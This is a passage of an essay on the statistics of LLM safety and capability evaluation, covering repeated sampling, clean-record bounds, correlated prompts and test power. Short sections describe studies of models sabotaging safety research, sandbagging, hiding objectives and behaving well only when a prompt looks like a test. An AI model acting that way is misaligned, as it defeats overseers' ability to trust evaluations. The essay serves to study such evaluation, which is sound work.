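*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, first three times each (the shallow test) and then 100 times each at temperature zero, with fewer runs at higher temperatures. In the shallow test the models scored between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1, which Broadwater considers uniformly strong. A conference version, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports that models with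 similar shallow scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two under repeated sampling, and that some changed places in the ranking.

It isn't clear that the extra runs caused the reordering. The shallow scoring gave half marks to some responses, while the deep failure rates were pass-fail, so the scoring changed along with the number of runs. Even the shallow test had separated one model from the others. According to the conference version, that model failed 32% of its shallow runs, and the other three failed between 7% and 11%.

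Shallow testing systematically underestimates the number of prompts that can fail, but not the average failure rate, so the conference version is only partly right that it underestimates how often models fail. A later and much larger experiment shows the difference. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times on each of two models, and then 150 times in a separate test.

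| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that failed, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of responses that failed, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The average hardly changed, while the number of prompts that had failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. The formulas predict this pattern. A prompt with a 1% failure probability has a 95% chance of passing all five runs, but only a 22% chance of passing all 150.

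The table also shows that these models are more like X than Y. If every prompt had the same 0.63% chance of failing on Gemma, about 61% of prompts would have failed at least once in 150 runs. Only 5% did, so the failures were concentrated in a small share of prompts.

### Two rates with the same name

Published attack success rates are often based on different numbers of attempts per prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on the same model. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. For the second, they collected one response per prompt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>) of working at least once in 392 independent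 attempts. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which method is better.

The same paper collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting to see the effect of the counting alone. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature.

The two rates diverged because the higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. An increase from 0% to 2% barely affects the single-attempt average, but it gives a prompt a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

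Repetition can make a model look far less safe even without a special attack method. An earlier study reported a 31% success rate for 160 plain prompts, each tried once on Llama 2 7B Chat. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that 83% of the same prompts succeeded at least once when each was tried 50 times on that model at a high temperature. The temperature probably explains some of the increase, and many of the 160 prompts weren't really harmful. Still, a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

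### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Tests of ability have the same problem. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) tested 37 combinations of a model and its agent software on 68 workplace tasks, with three attempts at each task. On average, the agents succeeded at least once on 66% of tasks but all three times on only 29%. Xiao chose tasks that separated models well, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

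The rule also changed the order of models in a broader set of 102 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had weighted scores of 53.9% and 54.6% when one success in three attempts was enough, but 45.5% and 30.0% when all three attempts had to succeed. Among the nine models for which Xiao gives full results, requiring three successes moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from last place to third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from sixth to last. The stricter score matters much more to a buyer who wants an agent to work unattended.

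Models can be highly inconsistent even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so these aren't typical easy questions.

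### Dividing a budget between prompts and runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 responses and wants to know a model's average failure rate on prompts of a certain kind. The evaluator could use 1,000 prompts once each, 50 prompts 20 times each, or something in between. Let N be the number of prompts and R the number of runs per prompt. Let B be the variance of the failure probabilities between prompts, and W the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the marks vary between runs of the same prompt. The variance of the estimated average is then

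variance = (B + W/R) / N

More runs per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. If the total number of responses is fixed at T = N × R, the variance is (R × B + W)/T, which is smallest when R is 1.

X and Y are the two extreme cases. X's marks never vary between runs, so B is 0.09 and W is 0. Y has the same chance of passing every prompt, so B is 0 and W is 0.0475. The table gives the standard error of each model's average, in percentage points.

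| How the 1,000 responses are used | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 200 prompts, 5 runs each | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 50 prompts, 20 runs each | 4.2 | 0.7 |

Repeating prompts makes the estimate for X much worse and does nothing for Y. Real models fall in between. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 16 models attempted 99 coding problems five times with each of two sets of instructions. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Most models ran at a low temperature of 0.3, so repetition may help more in a safety suite with many borderline prompts and a higher temperature.

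Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating repeated runs as separate prompts. Counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

One run per prompt is best only if new prompts are free. If they aren't, the best number of runs is

R = √((W / B) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one run))

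In Zhou and colleagues' data, W/B is about 0.28. If a new prompt costs 100 times as much as a run, the formula gives about five runs per prompt. A safety prompt that an expert has to write and check could easily cost that much.

Rewording a prompt may be a better use of money than repeating it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a budget among items, wordings and repeated runs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. The paper therefore recommends using all the available items first and then trying new wordings.

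If the evaluator cares only about the prompts in the suite, such as a fixed list of tasks that a model must never do, extra runs are useful once every prompt has had one. The only remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs, so extra runs are especially useful on prompts with uncertain results. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, split a budget of 1,100 responses between coding tasks and repeated runs, and used disagreements between runs to estimate the remaining error. Their confidence intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

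*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates a pass rate for every prompt and counts how many prompts exceed a chosen threshold, such as 95%. Five passes in five runs are weak evidence that a prompt's true pass rate is above 95%. If all pass rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability would be only 26%. The method uses the results so far to choose each new run, picking the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty in the count. On two sets of agent tasks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than spreading the runs evenly. On 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, it gained little because the model treated nearly all of them the same way.

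Evaluators can also use the content of the prompts to find hidden failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the results of the five-run test to predict which prompts were likely to fail, and used it to rank the prompts with no failures so far. The top 10% of that ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. A simpler method, picking prompts similar to ones that had already failed, worked almost as well. Most hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses. Because the method selects prompts that are likely to fail, the failure rate among them can't be used to estimate the rate across the suite.

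To measure what happens when someone can retry, an evaluator needs to run some prompts repeatedly. With 50 prompts and 20 runs each, the any-failure rate would be about 10% for X and 64% for Y, with standard errors of 4 and 7 points. That gap is easily large enough to rank them correctly, whereas 1,000 prompts with one run each would rank Y as safer.

A small pilot can show whether this matters before the evaluator spends the whole budget. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per prompt. If the evaluator ran 200 prompts twice, X would fail the same 20 or so prompts both times. Y would fail about 10 each time, usually with no prompt in common between the two runs. The rest of the budget could go to new prompts if the average matters most, or to more runs per prompt if users can keep trying.

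## What a clean record or a single failure proves about one model

When a model almost always passes, each pass-fail mark carries very little information. Information theory measures this with entropy, the average uncertainty that a result removes, in bits. A mark with failure probability p has an entropy of

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A single pass-fail result has 0.47 bits if the model fails 10% of the time, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%.

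On average, a mark provides no more information than its entropy about anything, including whether the model is safe, and in practice it provides much less. Suppose an evaluator considers a model equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. Finding out which is right would take one bit. On average, a single mark provides about 0.0006 bits and 500 marks provide at most 0.3, so a typical run of 500 leaves the evaluator unsure.

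Some runs are much more informative than the average. Candidate A's clean record on 500 items shifted the odds between these two rates by 3.6 bits, but even a model with a 0.5% failure rate would produce one only 8% of the time.

### The highest failure rate that fits a clean record

The 95% upper bound on A's failure rate, about 0.6%, came from solving (1 − p)<sup>500</sup> = 0.05. For a clean record on n independent items, solving the same equation with n in place of 500 gives

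upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Items, all passed | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Exact bound as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (candidate A) | 0.597% | 0.600% | 1 in 167 |
| 520 (the size of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests) | 0.574% | 0.577% | 1 in 174 |
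| 2,100 (the size of a Chinese subset of SafetyBench) | 0.143% | 0.143% | 1 in 701 |

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises A's bound to 0.9%. Published bounds follow two conventions. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for genetic designs refused none of 288 legitimate research requests, and the paper gives a 95% upper bound of 1.03%, which matches the formula above. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and would give A a bound of 0.74%.

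The bound is easy to misread as an estimate of the failure rate. A model that never fails would still get a bound of 26% from ten items, because the test is so small. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that nobody had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The bound also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that A's failure rate is below 0.6%, because that chance depends on how likely each failure rate was before the test.

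A clean record is weaker evidence if the developer kept trying until they got one. If ten versions of a model each have a 0.6% failure rate and each faces its own 500 items, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version passes every item. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing a system's settings after the test can also make the system look more reliable than it is.

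The bound also covers only the failures that the judge detects. If A's judge caught only 7 of every 24 failures, as GPT-5.5 did in Afrasyab's medical test, a bound of 0.6% on detected failures would allow a true failure rate of about 2%. Medical reviewers face the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before relying on a report of zero events.

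### How many passes it takes to shift the odds

Kaur asks how much a clean record should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares an elevated failure rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim that a model has halved the rate of harm. The likelihood ratio for a clean record on n independent prompts is

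[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]<sup>n</sup>

When p is small, the natural logarithm of this ratio is about −np(1 − r). The expected number of failures is np at the elevated rate and rnp at the acceptable rate, so the strength of the evidence depends on the difference between these two numbers. With r at 0.5, a clean record provides about 0.72 bits of evidence for each failure expected at the elevated rate.

Solving for n gives the number of prompts a model must pass without a failure to reduce by a given factor the odds that it has the elevated rate.

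| Elevated rate | Odds fall by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How much an evaluator needs to lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the prior odds and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A clean record on AdvBench's 520 prompts can reduce the odds of a 1% failure rate by a factor of ten. Reducing the odds of a 0.01% rate by the same factor would take about 90 times as many prompts.

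Kaur then assumes that no one can afford more than N independent prompts. If the evaluator needs the odds to fall by a factor of F, the lowest elevated rate that a clean record can address is about

ln F / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 prompts and r at 0.5, this rate is about 1 in 72,000 for a factor of 2 and 1 in 22,000 for a factor of 10. If the rate is any lower, a model could pass all 100,000 prompts and the odds would still shift by less than the chosen factor. Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem and argues that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not say that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because the true rates are largely unknown.

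### When one failure counts in a model's favour

One failure in n prompts has a likelihood ratio of

(1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]<sup>n−1</sup>

The factor 1/r comes from the failure, which is twice as likely at the elevated rate when r is 0.5. The rest comes from the n − 1 passes. The table gives Kaur's figures for 520 prompts, in bits, and adds the direction of the evidence.

| Elevated rate | Failures it predicts | Clean record | One failure |
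|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 3.78, safer | 2.77, safer |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.88, safer | 0.88, safer |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.38, safer | 0.63, less safe |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.04, safer | 0.96, less safe |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.004, safer | 1.00, less safe |

In the top two rows, one failure is evidence that the model is safe. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five of the 520 prompts on average, and one with a 0.5% rate would fail two or three, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. When the elevated rate is about 0.27%, one failure isn't evidence either way, because the expected numbers of failures at the two rates are 1.4 and 0.7, and the chance of exactly one is 35% at both. Below that, one failure is evidence for the elevated rate.

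Kaur emphasises another threshold: above a rate of about 0.13%, a clean record carries more bits than a single failure. At 1%, it carries 1.4 times as many. Both results point towards safety at that rate, and zero failures is better news than one, so the comparison doesn't mean that 520 passes could outweigh a failure. More simply, the table shows that turning one pass into a failure always moves the evidence about one bit towards the elevated rate. At 1%, this reduces the evidence in the model's favour from 3.78 bits to 2.77. At 0.001%, the passes provide almost no evidence, so nearly all of it comes from the failure.

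One bit of evidence only doubles the odds, so if an evaluator began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a model had a failure rate of 0.001% rather than 0.0005%, one failure would raise them to about 1 to 500. That change seems far too small for such a rare event because neither hypothesis allows for a much higher rate. An evaluator who sees one failure in 520 prompts should also consider a rate of 0.2%, which makes that result about 70 times as likely as a rate of 0.001% does.

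### What the impossibility result depends on

The impossibility result also depends on which hypotheses are compared. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing all 299 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate has a 22% chance, so a clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of only 4.5. It would favour a model that never fails over the 1% model by a factor of 20.

Setting r to zero makes this a comparison with a perfect model and lowers Kaur's limit from 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 144,000, the lowest limit that any acceptable rate gives. If the acceptable rate is 90% of the elevated one, the limit rises to about 1 in 14,000, because the two hypotheses then predict almost the same results. The impossibility result therefore holds for any r, but the exact limit depends on r.

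The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also fails borderline responses, would record more failures and might make them frequent enough to measure in a given category. But the evidence would then be about borderline responses, and an evaluator would still have to show how these relate to severe ones.

The budget of 100,000 is an assumption too. Spagliardi and colleagues collected about 370,000 marks for around $100, so responses can be cheap. Independent prompts are harder to get, especially for harms that only experts can write about.

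The most important assumption is that evaluators sample the model's ordinary responses and count the failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators can do much better if they have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

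Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version gives the same answers half the time. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Ordinary sampling would find no harmful answer in 500 attempts about 95% of the time. In practice, weights vary between responses, which makes the estimates noisier. Angell and colleagues still needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

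This is consistent with Kaur's theorem, which assumes that each trial fails at the model's ordinary rate. The "impossibility" therefore applies to ordinary sampling, not to testing in general. Developers have the weights of their own models, but outside evaluators often don't.

Importance sampling measures the failure rate on one prompt at a time, so someone still has to find the dangerous prompts. When Angell and colleagues reworded requests without trying to trick the model, some failure rates changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4, an open model, gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time for the worst of 25 rewordings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how the highest failure probability grows as more prompts are tested, and uses that trend to forecast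 failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

### Related prompts count for less

All the calculations so far treat the marks as independent, but many suites contain families of prompts that share a template or reword the same request. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others, so the later passes add little evidence.

The size of this effect follows from the variance of the failure rate. Suppose n prompts come in families of m, and the marks of any two prompts in the same family have a correlation of ρ. Each mark has a variance of p(1 − p). The correlations within a family multiply the variance of its total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each mark varies together with m − 1 others. If the families are independent of each other, the observed failure rate has a variance of

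p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent prompts would give the same variance if there were only

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

of them. This is the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, every prompt counts in full. If ρ is 1, a family counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out.

*Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and recorded whether each answer named individual people. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the number of answers has to be divided by 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, had about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.9. The divisor was therefore about 40, which made the confidence intervals six times as wide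 as they would have been if the questions were independent.

Suppose candidate A's 500 items are 50 families of ten. The simplest correction puts the effective sample size into the formula for the upper bound. Kaur warns against this because the effective sample size matches only the variance, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. In that model, each family's failure probability is drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the overall rate. The table gives A's 95% upper bound by both methods.

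| Correlation within a family | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 1.1% | 0.85% |
| 0.2 | 179 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

If the limit is 1% and the correlation is 0.1, A fails certification by the simple method but passes by the better one. At a correlation of 0.2, it fails by both. Certification therefore depends on the correlation, which can't be estimated from A's own results because 500 identical marks don't show which ones vary together. An evaluator has to estimate it from other models that failed some of the same items, or assume a cautious value.

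The correlation also changes with the judge's cut-off. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data carried as much information as about 217 independent observations when the cut-off was the median score, and 621 when it was the 95th percentile. An evaluator who wants the correlation between severe failures should therefore not estimate it from the average scores.

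Results from repeated runs need the same care, because the share of prompts with at least one bad response differs from the share of responses that are bad. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with at least one bad response is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of bad responses can't be calculated from the card, which gives only the number of prompts that produced one. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give too low a figure, because about half the responses to one of the four prompts were bad.

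When failures may come in clusters, a long run without failures can justify less confidence than a run with a few failures. Salako and Zhao (2022) found such cases for safety software in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Software that works for a long time and then fails repeatedly could produce a long failure-free run, while a few isolated failures are evidence against such clustering. These cases assume a cautious assessor who knows little beforehand, and they apply most naturally to systems that carry something over from one task to the next. An agent with a long memory might be such a system, but a chatbot that starts each test prompt afresh is not.

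### Tests that safe and unsafe models fail alike

Developers also hire experts to attack a model, adapting each attempt to the last response. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to such tests by replacing the two failure rates with two other probabilities. The chance that the procedure draws out harm is q<sub>1</sub> if the model is unsafe and q<sub>0</sub> if it is acceptable. If n independent campaigns find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

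[(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>

In Kaur's invented example, q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1. One campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 3.17 bits of evidence. About 4,400 passes on a fixed set of prompts would provide as much evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

A success in a campaign has a likelihood ratio of q<sub>1</sub>/q<sub>0</sub>, the campaign's success rate against unsafe models divided by its success rate against acceptable ones. If both rates are 90%, the ratio is 1, and neither a success nor a failure helps distinguish an unsafe model from an acceptable one. A test that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models can therefore be excellent or useless, depending on how often the same attack works against acceptable models.

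An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100 independent ones. A second trial has to start over with a different person or random seed.

To measure q<sub>1</sub>, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model they already know is unsafe. If the test finds nothing wrong with that model, passing the test can't show that another model is safe. To measure q<sub>0</sub>, they need acceptable models, so they can see how often the test wrongly fails them. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

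*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would try to sabotage safety research in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The study confirmed no attempts. An AI judge flagged a few cases, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers found it hard to tune the judge without examples of real sabotage, so they relied on people reading the transcripts. They also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught. The clean record is some evidence in favour of these models, but its strength depends on how often the same procedure would catch real sabotage, and the study had no real cases to test it on.

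Tests on models known to be unsafe have had mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded and the team without it failed, so q<sub>1</sub> depends on what the testers can see as well as on their methods. In the first phase of the final exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers missed a model that was hiding its abilities and flagged all three benign ones. A test that generally performed this way would be worthless, but five models are too few to estimate either probability.

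Even a good positive control may differ from the model under test. If the control misbehaves openly but the model under test behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, the measured q<sub>1</sub> will be too high, and a clean record will seem to be stronger evidence of safety than it is.

### One failure shows that a model can fail, but not how often

One confirmed example is enough to prove an existence claim, such as "this model can give working instructions for a poison." To judge a rate claim, such as "this model gives such instructions less than once in 10,000 requests," readers also need to know how many attempts the evaluator made and how it chose them.

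To test an existence claim, Kaur compares a model that can produce the harmful output with one that can't. If the testing procedure reports a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε. If ε is 5%, the odds that the model can produce the output rise by a factor of 20. A clean record hardly changes these odds if the behaviour is rare, because a model that can produce the output would usually pass too.

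To confirm a failure, it is usually better to have an expert read the response and check that the record belongs to the right model and settings than to rerun the prompt or the judge. A model that fails a prompt 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing a rerun, and that pass doesn't undo the harmful response already in the log. Rerunning the judge may repeat any mistake it made the first time.

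A harmful response can also prove a minimum failure rate for its prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each successive piece of text. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses to a prompt and add up their probabilities. If the judge is right that these responses are harmful, the model's failure rate on that prompt is at least the total. Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero until a harmful response appears. Their method requires access to the model's probabilities, and its bound applies only to the prompt tested.

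Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, similarly distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. Testers looking for faults choose difficult cases, so the number of failures they find depends heavily on which cases they choose. Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

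Evaluators can estimate a failure rate from difficult prompts if they know how much more common those prompts are in the test than in real use. They can then weight the results to correct for the difference, much as Angell and colleagues weight responses. Without that information, they can't tell whether a model with a long list of failures fails often or rarely in practice.

Candidate B's three failures show that it can fail and give its developer something to fix. If the developer retrains B on those three prompts and the new version passes all 500 items, its record will match A's but won't support the same 0.6% bound, because the developer used the items to choose the fix. To support that bound, the new version needs to pass 500 new items, preferably from families that the retraining didn't cover.

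## Telling models apart by their failure counts

Candidate A failed none of its 500 items and candidate B failed three. Two standard methods for judging whether A is really safer seem to give conflicting answers. An exact significance test gives a p-value of about 0.12, which most researchers would call inconclusive, but a Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 94% that A has the lower failure rate.

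### Why the two answers for A and B differ

The significance test assumes that the models are equally safe. Any of the 1,000 responses was then equally likely to be a failure, and the probability that all three failures were B's is

(500 × 499 × 498) / (1,000 × 999 × 998) ≈ 0.125

This is the p-value. The test is one-sided, because it ignores equally large gaps in B's favour.

The Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a description of which failure rates are plausible before the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as giving each model one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure. If the two models' results are independent, the probability that A has the higher rate is

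(498 × 499 × 500 × 501) / (999 × 1,000 × 1,001 × 1,002) ≈ 0.062

That leaves a probability of about 94%, given the data, that A has the lower failure rate. The p-value of 0.12 is the probability of the data if the models are equal, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the probability that A is safer.

The numbers are close to (1/2)<sup>3</sup> and (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, and the extra factor of a half comes from B's imaginary failure. If the prior gave A only the imaginary failure and B only the imaginary pass, the probability that A is worse would exactly equal the p-value. The test is therefore equivalent to a Bayesian analysis whose prior is slightly biased against A.

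The probability that A is safer depends on the prior. Suppose A and B are versions of the same model, and earlier versions failed about 1% of the time. If the evaluator counts this history as 500 extra test items for each model, with five failures each, the probability falls to 81%. The 94% also includes cases where A is only slightly safer. With flat priors, the probability that B's failure rate is at least half a percentage point higher than A's is about 55%.

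The usual test for two proportions makes the evidence here look stronger than it is. It assumes that the difference between the proportions follows a normal distribution, and it gives p = 0.04, which many people would report as significant. Bowyer and colleagues warn against this approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulated evaluations of 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. A and B have 500 items each, but with only three failures between them the approximation is still poor, and for A alone it gives a standard error of zero.

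### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose one model fails with probability p<sub>1</sub>, a safer one fails with probability p<sub>2</sub>, and each answers its own n items. The difference between their observed failure rates has a standard error of

SE = √([p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / n)

A one-sided 5% test calls the difference significant if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. Setting p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for n gives

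n = 2.487² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, this is 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, which matches Kaur's figure of about 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test requires 4,670 prompts per model. With 3,679 prompts each, the evaluator would expect about 37 failures from one model and 18 from the other. Detecting a halving of a lower failure rate takes about the same numbers of failures, so a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% requires about 37,000 prompts per model.

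Kaur also simulated how often suites of various sizes would detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

| Suite | Items | Statistical power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Kaur assumed the failure rates and used the same ones for every suite, so the table shows only the effect of suite size. Real models may fail much more often on one suite than on another. Four of the eight suites Kaur examined had adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%. The simulation used the normal approximation. Under that approximation, three failures against none is significant, so an exact test would have less power on the smaller suites.

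Low power also means the observed order is often wrong. If two models with true failure rates of 1% and 0.5% each answer 500 separate items, the safer one will have more failures about 13% of the time, and the two will tie about 10% of the time.

### Giving both models the same items

Evaluators can sometimes use far fewer items if both models answer the same ones. McNemar's test compares the models using only the items that one passes and the other fails, since the rest don't help to rank them. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses the exact version of the test. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favor either model, so the p-value comes from a binomial distribution with a probability of one half.

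Suppose the models fail 1% and 0.5% of the time, and the riskier model fails every item that the safer one fails. They then disagree on 0.5% of items, always in the same direction. An evaluator needs five such disagreements for significance at the 5% level, because four have a one-sided p-value of 1/16 and five have one of 1/32. For an 80% chance of at least five, the test has to produce about 6.7 disagreements on average. This takes 6.7/0.005, or about 1,350 shared items, compared with 3,679 items per model if each model is tested on separate items.

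The saving depends on how many failures the models share. The table uses the normal approximation, which slightly underestimates the number of items needed when the models disagree on few of them. In the best case, it gives 1,230 items, while the exact test needs 1,350.

| Share of the safer model's failures that the riskier model also fails | Items on which they disagree | Shared items needed |
|---|---|---|
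| 100% | 0.5% | 1,230 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 1,480 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2,470 |
| 1% (expected by chance) | 1.49% | 3,680 |
| 0% | 1.5% | 3,700 |

The gain from pairing disappears if the models' failures are unrelated. Failures can be unrelated because the models have different weaknesses, or because each model has the same small chance of failing any given prompt, so random sampling determines which ones it fails. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) therefore recommends estimating how often two models will agree before choosing the size of a paired test.

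A and B already answered the same 500 items, but they have no failures in common. They differ on three items, all of which B failed, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1/8, almost the same as before. Sharing items still makes sense because it requires writing only one set and prevents either model from getting an easier set by chance.

### Which items the result is about

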